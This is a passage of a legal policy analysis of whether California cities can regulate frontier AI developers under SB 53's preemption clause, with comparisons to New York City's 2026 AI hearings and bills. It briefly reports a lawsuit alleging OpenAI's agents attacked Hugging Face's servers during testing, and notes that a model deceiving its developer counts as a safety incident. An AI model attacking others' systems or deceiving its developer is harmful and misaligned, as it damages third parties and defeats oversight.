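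The main statute is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General and district attorneys can enforce it, as can the city attorneys of San Francisco and of cities with more than 750,000 people (Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose). Other city prosecutors need the district attorney's consent. A court can order a company to stop the practice and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. State law also lets any city attorney sue to end a public nuisance in the city.

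Bonta's November 2026 suit against OpenAI applies both kinds of law to how a frontier developer handles dangerous models. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces the claim that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. These are allegations, and the court has not yet decided whether the two laws cover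 this conduct.

If they do, a large city's attorney could bring a similar case. San Francisco's would be well placed to do so, because OpenAI has its headquarters there. Other cities would find a nuisance claim harder, because they would have to show that the nuisance existed within their limits even though the damaged servers were elsewhere. Another 2025 state law, AB 316, would help any city that sued because, according to Latham & Watkins, it stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

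City attorneys cannot seek SB 53's penalties because Section 22757.15 reserves them for the Attorney General. A city attorney who thinks a developer has violated its own framework can send the evidence to the Attorney General's office and ask it to act.

It is less clear whether a city attorney could sue over the same breach under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Developers would argue that the Legislature gave enforcement to one official and that such suits would let city attorneys get around that limit. The city would answer that Section 22757.15 restricts only the penalty "described in this section" and that Section 5(c) preserves remedies under existing law.

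Precedent gives the city some support. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to base an unfair competition claim on a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it. The Legislature could also have blocked such claims expressly. California's privacy act, which the ban's wording resembles, bars anyone from using it as the basis for a private lawsuit under another law, but SB 53 has no similar sentence. The city's reading seems stronger, but a cautious city attorney would rely mainly on claims of unfairness or deception, which do not depend on SB 53.

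If a city attorney won a court order requiring a developer to hire auditors, the developer would have only a weak argument that Section 5(f) bars the order as local regulation, because it would come from a state court under state law. In practice, though, a settlement can shape a company's conduct as much as an ordinance does. Lawsuits are still a poor substitute for rules, because they usually follow the conduct they address and an order binds only the company that the city sued.

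### Who hears about an incident

A developer may send SB 53's 24-hour warning of imminent danger to a local agency, so a city's police department could be the first public body to learn that a frontier model is endangering people. The developer initially chooses which authority to warn, and may choose a federal agency instead.

This gives only limited early warning, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. Only the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, can trigger a warning before anyone is hurt.

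Local officials have no right to the incident reports that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 does not list cities or counties among the bodies that may receive them. The Office could perhaps alert a city to a danger without handing over the report, since nothing in SB 53 expressly forbids that.

A city ordinance that required developers to send the city copies of their critical safety incident reports would probably fall under the ban, because responding to such incidents is one of the topics a frontier AI framework must cover. The city can ask developers to share copies voluntarily, and its officials can report incidents through the public reporting channel that the Office of Emergency Services must provide.

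SB 53 exempts incident reports from the Public Records Act when a developer submits them to the Office of Emergency Services, but it does not mention 24-hour warnings that go to a local police department. A journalist could therefore ask the department for the warning, though the department might refuse under the Public Records Act's general exemption for police investigation records.

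## Could a city defeat the ban in court?

A city probably could not defeat the ban in court. California's constitution protects cities from state interference mainly in running their own affairs, such as hiring staff and spending city money, and testing private companies' AI models is very different. A city with its own charter would still have a serious argument, because the Legislature never explained why cities should stay out of this subject.

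Section 5(f) plainly covers the earlier example of a San Francisco ordinance that requires independent audits of frontier models before release. To win in court, the city would therefore have to show that the Legislature lacked the power to override the ordinance.

### The ordinary test for conflicts

Article XI, section 7 of the state constitution gives cities and counties their police power, which lets them make and enforce local rules "not in conflict with general laws" of the state. A local rule that conflicts with those laws is void.

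The leading account of what counts as a conflict is the California Supreme Court's *Sherwin-Williams Co. v. City of Los Angeles* (1993). A local law conflicts with state law if it does any of the following:

- duplicates state law, for example by creating a local crime identical to a state one;
- contradicts state law, for example by setting a lower speed limit than the one the state has fixed;
- enters a field that state law fully occupies.

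The Legislature can occupy a field by saying so, or courts can infer that it has. They infer it if state law covers the subject so completely that it has clearly become the state's business alone. They can also infer it if state law covers part of the subject and either its terms show that the state will not tolerate local additions, or a local rule would burden people passing through more than it would help the city.

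The case concerned a Los Angeles anti-graffiti ordinance that required shops to keep spray paint and broad-tipped marker pens out of customers' reach. Two paint makers sued. State law already banned the sale of spray paint to minors and made shops post a warning about vandalism. Both lower courts sided with the companies, but the Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because the state had not regulated how shops displayed paint.

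San Francisco would have a fairly strong argument that its audit ordinance neither duplicates nor contradicts SB 53. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to hire any, so the ordinance would add a new duty, and a developer could obey both laws.

The ordinance would fail on the third ground. In *Sherwin-Williams*, the court had no doubt that a 1981 clause preempting "all local government regulations" on the sale and possession of larger paint cans expressly occupied that field. That clause no longer applied by the time Los Angeles acted. Section 5(f) is just as explicit in preempting local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. That would settle the case for a county or a city without a charter.

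### The charter-city test

San Francisco is a charter city, which gives it an extra defense under article XI, section 5 of the California Constitution. A charter city's rules on "municipal affairs" prevail over inconsistent state laws, but on every other subject it must follow state law like any other city.

The constitution does not define municipal affairs, and in 1903 one justice complained about its "wild words". The modern test comes from the California Supreme Court's *California Fed. Savings & Loan Assn. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991). The California Supreme Court's *State Bldg. & Constr. Trades Council v. City of Vista* (2012) sets it out as four questions:

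1. Does the local rule regulate something that can be called a municipal affair?
2. Do the local rule and the state law really conflict?
3. Does the state law address a matter of statewide concern?
4. Is the state law reasonably related to that concern, and narrow enough to avoid needless interference in local government?

State law overrides the charter city's rule if the answer to all four questions is yes, or if the subject is not a municipal affair.

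Los Angeles lost the 1991 case. The city charged most businesses a yearly licence tax, but the state had replaced local taxes on savings banks with a single state tax. The court agreed that a city's taxes are normally its own affair. But it found that taxing savings banks was a statewide concern because the banks were in a national crisis, state and federal agencies did almost all the regulating, and the total tax burden affected the banks' survival.

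Vista, a city in San Diego County, won the 2012 case. Its voters had adopted a charter after officials told them it would let the city stop paying "prevailing wages", the local going rates that state law requires on public construction. The city then hired contractors for two fire stations without requiring those wages. A federation of construction unions argued that low pay on city projects would drag down wages across the region. The court held that the state needed more than an "abstract state interest" to control how a city spends its own money on its own buildings.

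### The audit ordinance as a municipal affair

San Francisco might lose on the first question, whether its ordinance is a municipal affair. In *Sherwin-Williams*, Los Angeles, also a charter city, essentially conceded that its rule on displaying spray paint was not a municipal affair, and the California Supreme Court agreed in a footnote. If the way local shops display spray paint isn't a municipal affair, the testing of models that people use all over the world surely isn't either. But the footnote is short and nobody contested the point, so a judge might assume that the ordinance is a municipal affair and go on to the other questions.

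The city could argue that Section 5(f) doesn't apply to charter cities because it never mentions them. Courts sometimes avoid the constitutional issue this way. In a 1969 case about San Jose's wages, the court read the state's prevailing wage law as not covering a charter city. But Section 5(f) applies to a "city and county", and the only one in the state is San Francisco, which is a charter city, so that phrase would apply to nothing if the ban didn't cover charter cities.

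San Francisco's best argument is on the third question, whether there is a statewide concern. In *California Federal*, the Legislature had declared that local taxes on savings banks were "divergent and competing" and impaired uniform regulation. SB 53 has no comparable finding about local AI rules. The omission is more noticeable because the Legislature did include a finding in Section 6 to justify keeping incident reports from the public, as the constitution requires for limits on public access. The city could also argue that the state had no patchwork of local rules to fix, since nobody had named an ordinance on the subject.

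The missing finding of statewide concern would weaken the state's case but probably not decide it, because such findings don't bind the courts. In *Vista*, the Legislature had twice declared prevailing wages on public projects a matter of statewide concern. The California Supreme Court said it gave such statements great weight but still ruled for the city, because the question is one of constitutional law for judges. The California State Treasurer's *Charter City Powers*, a guide for public borrowers, also says the Legislature cannot itself determine what is a municipal affair.

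Proving that the ban was a concession to industry would not help the city much either. In *Sherwin-Williams*, the paint makers offered a letter from the bill's author calling the bill a compromise among all interested parties. The court refused to consider the letter because a single legislator's account of motives is ordinarily inadmissible, and added that it would have made no difference anyway.

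San Francisco would then base its argument on safety. OpenAI has its headquarters there, and the city's residents and emergency services might be the first to deal with an accident. Protecting people from danger is a traditional use of the police power.

The state would answer that a harm of this size would extend beyond the city. SB 53's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and the servers that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026 belonged to another company. Courts have accepted broader statewide concerns than these. The California Court of Appeal (2020) counted public safety and health among the statewide concerns that justified applying a state law on local policing to Huntington Beach, a charter city. The court later ruled against the city's plan to ask for voter identification in municipal elections because the integrity of elections is a statewide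 concern.

Harm that crosses city limits is a reason for the state to regulate, but it isn't obviously a reason to stop a city from adding protection. The state's best justification for being the only regulator is that the burdens of a local rule cross city limits too. A developer normally releases the same model everywhere, so if San Francisco's audit delayed a release by three months, a business in Fresno would wait just as long, and its owner can't vote in San Francisco's elections. Several cities could also demand different audits of the same model. This resembles the problem in *California Federal*, where the state wanted control over the combined burden of separate local taxes. The California Supreme Court held there that if a matter concerns both the state and its cities, judges should resolve doubt in the state's favor.

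### Is the ban narrow enough?

The fourth question often decides these cases. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) wrote that it was "as usual" the decisive one in a more recent defeat for Huntington Beach.

San Francisco could argue that minimum state requirements, which cities could exceed, would have served the state's purpose just as well. The ban overrides even an ordinance that copies SB 53 word for word, or one that only requires developers to send the fire department a document they have already published. Neither ordinance would delay a release or impose a competing standard. The city could add that Newsom has asked Congress to let California go further than federal law, but SB 53 doesn't let cities do the same with state law.

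The state would reply that the ban takes away very little. It covers one kind of risk at a few companies and leaves cities their purchasing, zoning and general business rules. In *California Federal*, the court was reassured that taxes on savings banks had raised only about $17 million a year, roughly 0.8% of Los Angeles's budget, so the city's power to tax remained largely intact. Cities would lose even less here, since no city is known to have used the power the ban removes.

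San Francisco could also cite *Vista*, in which the California Supreme Court suggested that a law with wide reach has a better claim to serve a statewide concern than one aimed at a few. SB 53 applies to very few companies. But the prevailing wage law in *Vista* was narrow in a different way, because it governed how public agencies spent money on their own construction projects. Section 5(f) only stops a city from regulating others and does not affect its budget.

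Past results also favor the state. *Municipal taxes are almost always municipal affairs*, an article on SCOCAblog, which covers the California Supreme Court, counts 83 charter-city cases, of which cities won 37. Cities won 26 of the 29 cases about municipal finance but only 11 of the other 54, or about one in five. An audit ordinance clearly belongs with the 54, but those cases cover very different subjects, so the figure is not San Francisco's chance of winning.

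A city's victory in court might be narrow or temporary. Under Section 5(a), if a court finds one application of SB 53 invalid, the rest of the law survives, so a judge could free charter cities from the ban and leave it in force for other local governments. The Legislature could then try again with better evidence, because *California Federal* allows a state law to prevail later if the state shows a need it had not shown before.

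The case would also take time. Los Angeles passed its spray paint ordinance in November 1990, but a trial judge blocked much of it, and the city did not win until February 1993. Developers would release several generations of frontier models during a delay that long.

### A clause outside the codes

California Globe's *What Are Statutes Other Than Codes* explains that California sorts most of its statutes into 29 codes by subject and leaves some provisions "uncodified", or outside the codes. SB 53 added a chapter each to the Business and Professions Code and the Labor Code, and a section to the Government Code, but section 5, which contains the ban on local rules, is uncodified. The ban therefore doesn't appear with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in the Business and Professions Code. It is in the text of the bill as enacted, chapter 138 of the 2025 statutes.

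The ban is uncodified, which makes it harder to find but not weaker. A California appeals court wrote in 2014 that an uncodified provision is "fully a part of the statutory law", citing a 1937 California Supreme Court decision, according to an excerpt published by the legal research service Alexi. In *Sherwin-Williams*, all the justices treated the 1981 clause, which was also uncodified, as a valid expression of the Legislature's intent.

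The justices disagreed about how long the preemption clause lasted. The 1981 law covered only paint cans larger than six ounces. In 1988 the Legislature rewrote the same section of the Penal Code to cover cans of every size, and did not repeat the clause. The majority held that the clause belonged to the 1981 act alone, so it no longer protected paint sellers from local rules, even for the larger cans. Chief Justice Malcolm Lucas dissented because he thought it unreasonable to conclude that legislators had dropped their policy through a minor amendment that never mentioned it.

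The same thing could happen to SB 53. The Governor has recommended strengthening the act. If the Legislature rewrote the developers' duties in 2027 without restating the ban, a city could argue that the ban covered only the 2025 version, because Section 5(f) begins "This act preempts".

The state would probably win this argument. Another section of the Penal Code expressly preserved local rules on the sale of spray paint, so the Legislature had to override it again each time, and the majority called the facts "peculiar" and the case "unique". SB 53 has no such background rule. Section 5(f) also overrides a described category of local law, whereas the 1981 clause only declared what the Legislature intended "in enacting this act". Legislators who want to keep the ban could still avoid the argument by repeating one sentence, and those who want to end the ban should repeal it openly.

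### The reach back to January 1, 2025

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but its ban also covers local rules adopted in 2025. A city would have little legal ground to complain that this is unfairly retroactive. Article XI, section 7 allows only local rules that do not conflict with state law, so a city's rules are always subject to later state law. In *California Federal*, for example, the state ended a licence tax that Los Angeles had been collecting from savings banks and similar companies for decades.

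The cutoff date narrows the ban, because without it Section 5(f) would override local rules of any age. The date matters most for an ordinance that a city passed in 2025, while the bill was pending or waiting to take effect.

The ban probably would not undo everything a 2025 ordinance had already done. Courts presume that a statute operates only from its effective date unless the Legislature clearly provides otherwise, and Section 5(f) specifies which rules are banned by their adoption date but doesn't say when those rules lose their force. The most likely reading is that a 2025 ordinance was valid until the end of that year, so a city could still collect a fine for a violation in October 2025 but not for one in February 2026.

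### Does the ban stop at its own words?

A developer might also challenge a local rule that Section 5(f) does not cover, such as one on the catastrophic risks of smaller models. It would have to argue that SB 53 occupies a wider field by implication, and that the act's findings about smaller companies show that the Legislature reserved the decision on regulating them for itself.

The argument that SB 53 implicitly occupies the whole field of AI risk has some support. In 2005 the California Supreme Court struck down Oakland's ordinance on predatory lending even though the state's lending law had no preemption clause. But SB 53 does have such a clause. If the act also occupied the whole field, it would override even an ordinance from 2023, and the date in Section 5(f) and the word "specifically" would have no effect.

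Courts have also been cautious about finding implied preemption of local rules. In *Galvan v. Superior Court* (1969), a San Francisco gun case that Alexi excerpts, the court looked for a "patterned approach" to a subject and did not treat scattered statutes as occupying a field. The Environmental Law Reporter's *People ex rel. Deukmejian v. Mendocino, County of* (1984) summarizes a ruling from that year. Mendocino County voters had banned spraying certain herbicides from aircraft, and the ban survived even though state law permitted the spraying. According to the summary, the state statute required compliance with all other laws. Section 5(c) of SB 53 similarly keeps duties under other law in place. A court would therefore probably read SB 53 as occupying only the field that the words of Section 5(f) describe.

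But those words do not protect a local rule that contradicts state law. In 2016, Monterey County voters approved Measure Z, which banned new oil and gas wells and the underground disposal of their wastewater in the county's unincorporated areas. The California Supreme Court struck down those bans in 2023 in *Chevron U.S.A. v. Cnty. of Monterey*. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the court found that the measure contradicted a statute that puts a state supervisor in charge of how companies drill and operate wells.

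SB 53 gives no state official comparable authority over how developers build or release models, so a local rule that Section 5(f) does not cover has little to conflict with. That could change if the Legislature adopts the Governor's proposals for state safety standards and emergency shutdown orders. A city rule that interfered with a state official's decisions about a model could then be void even if Section 5(f) did not cover it.

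## Would cities regulate frontier developers if they could?

At least one large city, New York, wants to regulate frontier developers. In autumn 2026 its City Council considered a package of AI rules, some of which resemble requirements in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The Council also questioned five of the largest developers in public, one of which came only after a subpoena. It does not appear to have passed the package by early December, and there is little evidence that any Californian city wanted similar rules.

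### New York City's hearings

Council Speaker Julie Menin announced the package on September 25, 2026, and invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, to testify. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Menin compared the bills to a course she had taught at Columbia University on what cities should do when the federal government is deregulating or failing to act. She said that New York regulates barber shops and nail salons, but AI has very little regulation.

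On October 5 all 51 Council members met as a single committee for the first time since 2022. None of the five chief executives came. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that three former employees of AI companies testified: Coxon, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI. Coxon told the Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He said a "kill switch", one of the Council's own proposals, might help in the short term, but the world needed a slowdown in developing frontier models. A city has no obvious way to order such a slowdown.

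Policy and research staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared by video. KSAT reported that they said they were open to some of the Council's suggestions. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, welcomed "smart regulation" and said that state and local governments had a role in developing frameworks. His view of local government was more favorable than the one in Anthropic's 2025 letter on SB 53. But the reports of the hearing don't show any of the companies endorsing a particular bill.

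In the sharpest exchange, Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was remotely acceptable. She said developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer had publicly stated a demanding standard that a council could later hold against the company, but the exchange over percentages did not make that clear.

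SpaceXAI did not attend the hearing. Menin had subpoenaed the unit on September 28, her first use of the Council's subpoena power (Tissera 2026, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI*). The other four companies had agreed to appear under oath (Stan 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*). SpaceX replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. By October 13 the company had agreed to testify, according to *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (Bot Mutiny 2026), a blog post that relays CNBC's reporting.

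The company testified before the Council's technology committee on October 16. Devin Kim, who says SpaceXAI fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot Grok, testified that only three of its 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training while he was there. The company's representative, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said under oath that she did not know about his dismissal or his allegations. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Menin showed Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds.

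Because SpaceX gave in, no judge had to decide whether the Council could compel it to appear. The episode shows that a large city can put enough pressure on a developer to get a witness. It is unclear whether a city would succeed against a more determined developer, or with less press attention.

### The ten bills

CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the Council was considering ten AI bills. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes the main ones in the most detail. The last column of this table is an inference about what would connect each measure to New York City.

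| Proposal | What it would do | Connection to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and shutdown | Ban the sale, marketing or deployment in the city of certain AI models without outside validation and a way for a human operator to shut them down; penalties up to $25,000 per instance | Sale or use in the city |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific AI-related threat to public health or safety | Work in the city |
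| Complaint awards | Pay 25% of what the city recovers to the person whose complaint led to the recovery | The city's own enforcement |
| Right to sue | Let people harmed by foreseeable misuse of an AI system sue a company that lacked reasonable safeguards | Harm to a New Yorker |
| Incident disclosure | Require disclosure of certain AI safety incidents; city agencies might have to report theirs within 24 hours | Depends on whose incidents it covers |

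Under the validation bill, validators would examine performance, privacy and whether a system treats groups of people unequally, as well as catastrophic risk. If a California city copied the bill, Section 5(f) would probably override only part of it. The award for complaints is probably the measure that BKReader calls Introduction 2605, which Menin introduced in October.

The effect of a $25,000 penalty would depend on what counts as an "instance". If each model is one instance, a company with billions of dollars in revenue could treat the penalty as a small fee. If each sale or user is one, the total could quickly exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

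The New York City Council seems not to have voted on the AI package in the two months after the October 5 hearing. Its press releases from late October to mid-November announce votes on other subjects, and on December 3 it passed e-bike rules. Two months is not long for the Council, though. On November 12 it voted 44–5 for Introduction 891, which bans surveillance pricing, or using personal data to set a different price for each customer. The Council numbers bills in order, and Introduction 919 dates from May 20, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), so the pricing ban took nearly six months or more. The AI package could still pass in 2027, perhaps with changes, or it could die in committee.

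### How a city reaches a company whose models come from elsewhere

A developer can train a model in Texas, test it in San Francisco and run it on servers in Virginia. New York City cannot inspect any of those places, but it can regulate what the company sells to people in the city.

The surveillance pricing ban applies to the price a New York customer pays, wherever the retailer's pricing algorithm runs. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection investigates complaints and can impose penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The validation bill would similarly regulate the sale of a model in New York but not its training.

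Companies sometimes argue that state or local sales rules unconstitutionally control business in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs outside California. A city defending an AI sales rule would rely on that decision. It might still lose, because the justices disagreed about when a local benefit is too small to justify the burden on interstate trade.

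A sales rule's strength depends on the size of the market. Since a developer normally releases the same model everywhere, it must either meet the city's requirement for all its customers or stop serving the city. Leaving New York would be expensive. If a town of 30,000 people passed the same ordinance, a developer could block the town's users, or ignore it and wait for a lawsuit.

A rule about sales would also miss some of the worst risks, which can arise before a model is sold. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, so a requirement to validate a model before deployment would not have applied. SB 53's reports on internal use at least cover the period before deployment.

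Cities can also set conditions for what they buy, as New York already does. In November 2025 its City Council approved the GUARD Act, a package of bills that sets standards for the AI systems city agencies develop, buy or use, and creates an office to oversee them. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez contrasted the bills with "voluntary guidelines", according to the New York City Council (2025). The standards do not apply when a developer sells the same model to other customers.

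Local offices are the third point of contact. AI companies have expanded quickly in New York, and a city's labour rules can protect the people who work there. But the staff who know most about catastrophic risk probably work mainly at headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco. A San Francisco whistleblower ordinance would cover more of those staff than a New York one. The ban therefore restricts the city with the best physical access to frontier developers.

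### New York's own limits

New York City also has to work within state law, and Menin acknowledges this on other subjects. When the Council passed its e-bike bills, a reporter asked her about requiring licence plates. She supported the idea but said that legally only the state could do it, according to CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills* (2026).

New York's constitution lets local governments adopt laws that are "not inconsistent" with the state's general laws. As in California, the state can also reserve a whole field for itself. A recent ruling suggests that courts will not infer that it has done so merely because it has passed a law on the subject. In *Glen Oaks Village Owners v. City of New York* (2025), New York's highest court rejected building owners' argument that a state climate law left no room for the city's limits on greenhouse gas emissions from large buildings.

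The state law closest to the Council's bills is the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to it, Senate Bill 8828, on March 27, 2026. The amendment requires developers to be transparent and sets up a state office to oversee their reporting, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Much of its language follows California's. The New York State Senate has published what appears to be the Assembly's version, which defines a critical safety incident by the same four kinds of event as SB 53.

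If New York's legislators also copied the ban on local rules, it would override much of the Council's package as it applies to frontier developers. If they did not, the city has a good argument under *Glen Oaks* that its rules can coexist with the state's. News coverage of the package mentions no such ban, and Menin, who was quick to name a state obstacle for e-bikes, does not name one for AI in that coverage. This is only indirect evidence, but the enacted text, chapter 96 of New York's 2026 laws, settles the question.

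New York State may also take over part of the subject later. A bill that State Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026 would establish third-party verification of large frontier developers' compliance with the state's requirements (New York State Senate, 2026). If it passed, developers could argue that a separate city validation of the same models conflicts with the state's system. The city would answer that its validation checks the safety of the product, not compliance with the state's rules.

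### Local rules under Texas and Illinois law

Texas has gone further than California in restricting its cities. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also from 2025, overrides any ordinance, rule or other local regulation about the use of AI systems. The clause isn't limited to frontier developers or catastrophic risk, and it applies to local rules regardless of when they were adopted. It would override a Houston rule on how landlords use AI to screen tenants, while SB 53's ban wouldn't affect the same rule in a Californian city. Because the clause refers to the "use" of AI systems, a city might argue that it doesn't cover rules on how companies develop them, though a Texas court would probably read it broadly.

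Illinois courts presume that cities can regulate alongside the state, whereas in California a detailed state law can bar local rules by implication. The Illinois constitution gives cities of more than 25,000 people, including Chicago, "home rule" powers that the legislature can limit only by saying so expressly. SB 315, the state's 2026 frontier AI law, would therefore stop Chicago from adding its own requirements only if it contains a clause to that effect.

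These laws show that state legislators can restrict cities more broadly than SB 53 does, or regulate frontier AI without restricting them at all.

### Do cities have the competence?

New York City's record is the best reason to doubt that cities would regulate frontier developers. A 2021 ordinance, Local Law 144, requires employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for racial and gender bias and to publish the results. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli later found critical flaws in the law's definitions and in how the city carried it out, according to Queens Ledger's *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill*. Council Member Julie Won's Introduction 919 would create an AI oversight office in the consumer agency to take complaints and recommend enforcement. Hoodline (2026) reports that its supporters see it as a way to fix those flaws. The bill was still in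 committee, according to intro.nyc.

This history is relevant because the validation bill has a similar design. A company would get an outside test of its system, and the city would check that it had done so. Hiring tools are easier to test because an auditor can compare how often a tool selects men and women, or applicants of different races. Experts have not agreed on a comparable test for whether a model could evade its developer's control. The city would not have to run the tests, but it would have to decide whose tests to accept.

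New York's technology office raised a different objection in 2024, when the Council was considering rules for the city's own AI tools. Alex Foard, testifying for the office, said that rules could become outdated very quickly and that amending them would take time better spent on flexible guidance, according to a transcript from citymeetings.nyc (2024). Menin, then an ordinary member, called this "shocking", because the purpose of such rules was to ensure the city used its tools fairly and responsibly. The bill, Introduction 926, became part of the GUARD Act a year later. Foard's objection applies more strongly to rules for frontier developers than to rules for city agencies, because a mayor can tell an agency to stop using a tool while the rules are updated but has no such power over OpenAI.

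Smaller cities have even fewer resources. In 2023 Williamsport, a Pennsylvania city of fewer than 30,000 people, had no AI policy and was still moving its processes onto computers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With little federal guidance, US cities take lead on AI policymaking* (2023). The same article describes cities coping by borrowing ideas from others. Kate Garman Burns, whose nonprofit MetroLab Network was working with 45 local governments on shared guidance, said the question she heard most was what other people were doing. In Tempe, Arizona, one official led the writing of an ethical AI policy that the city council adopted within months of ChatGPT's release.

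A copied ordinance is easy to write, and parts of it would be easy to enforce. A city attorney can check without technical expertise whether a developer has published its frontier AI framework or filed a report by the deadline. Showing that the developer broke its own framework is much harder, because the evidence is inside the company. Local Law 144 also shows that a rule that is easy to adopt can go largely unenforced if nobody looks for violations. New York's proposed 25% award is meant to solve this by paying insiders and members of the public to look for them.

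Hearings need even less. The Council's staff had to choose witnesses, prepare questions and threaten a lawsuit. The public heard Kim's claim about the size of SpaceXAI's safety team, a figure SB 53 does not require companies to disclose. The companies' testimony was less useful, partly because they chose whom to send. Castillo Madrid worked in government affairs and could not answer the most important allegation.

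An older case suggests that a city can regulate a frightening new technology without being expert in it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on plans for genetic engineering research at Harvard and MIT. It called for a pause on the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, to study the question. The panel recommended letting the research go ahead under federal safety guidelines, with some additions. In 1977 the council required every laboratory in the city to follow those rules, including private ones that the federal guidelines did not bind.

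Cambridge succeeded because it had existing rules to copy and local sites to inspect. A city that wants to regulate frontier AI has fewer rules to copy, since SB 53 lets each company write its own safeguards. Only a few cities have a frontier developer's offices within their limits.

### The record in California

Californian cities have acted early on other technologies. In 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other agencies from using facial recognition, and Oakland and Berkeley soon did the same. San José was among the cities that adopted guidelines on generative AI in 2023. All of these rules apply to the cities' own staff and don't regulate how technology companies build their products.

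There is much less evidence about frontier AI. Neither SB 53's legislative record nor the coverage of New York's hearings mentions an ordinance regulating frontier developers in San Francisco, Berkeley, Oakland, Los Angeles, San José or their counties. This is weak evidence that no council ever considered one, because a member's request for a draft or a motion that died in committee might appear only in the city's own files. No Californian official in this material cites SB 53 as a reason for holding back, but a city attorney who told a supervisor that an ordinance would be void would probably do so in private.

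Before September 2025, nothing in SB 53 stopped a Californian city from regulating frontier developers, and the lack of any known attempt suggests that few wanted to. But New York's Council did not announce its package until September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation had made catastrophic risk front-page news. By then California's ban had been in force for nearly nine months, so what cities did before 2026 is a poor guide to what they would have done later.

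Without the ban, San Francisco would also have had reasons not to regulate frontier developers. They employ many of its residents, and a company can move its offices more easily than a city can replace the company. Even Menin, whose city depends less on these companies, took care to say that she wanted New York to stay "the AI capital of the world". Most Californian cities lack New York's market, consumer agency and staff, and would probably not have tried to regulate. Only San Francisco, where the companies have their headquarters, and Los Angeles, the state's largest local market, would have a realistic chance of acting.

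## Do stronger rules become less likely when only the state may make them?

Stronger rules probably do become less likely, but how much less depends on how local rules affect state legislators. A city's ordinance can give them a model to copy, or it can persuade them that someone has already dealt with the problem. Research on smoking rules has found both effects, and California looks like a state where local rules make stronger state rules more likely. The likely loss is smaller for frontier AI than for smoking, mainly because so few cities would have acted.

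### More places to start

The usual argument for local power is that it allows more policy experiments. Diller (2007), in *Intrastate Preemption*, counts about 15,000 municipalities and 3,000 counties in the United States, against 50 states. He argues that city councils take up issues that state legislators avoid because they dislike risk or fear offending well-funded interest groups. If a local policy works, other cities copy it, and eventually the state may too. Briffault, Davidson and colleagues, in *The Troubling Turn in State Preemption*, make a similar argument, noting that cities acted on minimum wages and paid sick leave while national politics was deadlocked.

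Suppose, for illustration, that the state has a 10% chance each year of adopting a stronger rule on frontier developers, and each of five cities has a 5% chance. If all six decide independently, the chance that at least one acts in a given year is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95⁵, or about 30%. If only the state may act, the chance is 10%.

City and state rules count equally toward the 30%. About 20 of those 30 percentage points come from cases where the state does nothing and the new rule applies only in one city or a few. Only a large city's rule is likely to have wider effects.

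Five is also a high estimate for the number of cities. If only San Francisco and Los Angeles would seriously consider acting, the chance that someone acts falls from 30% to about 19%.

Governments also don't decide independently of one another. New York City's Council announced its bills, and Newsom his proposals, within a few months of the attack on Hugging Face. If cities acted only in years when the state also acted, the chance of at least one new rule would stay at 10%. The true chance lies somewhere between 10% and what it would be if governments decided independently.

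The sum also leaves out the effect of one government's decision on another's. Suppose a city rule doubles the state's chance of acting the following year, from 10% to 20%. Averaged over the years with and without a city rule, the state's chance rises to about 12%. If a city rule instead halves the state's chance, the average falls to about 9%. Arithmetic can't show which case is closer to the truth.

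### Do local rules lead to state rules?

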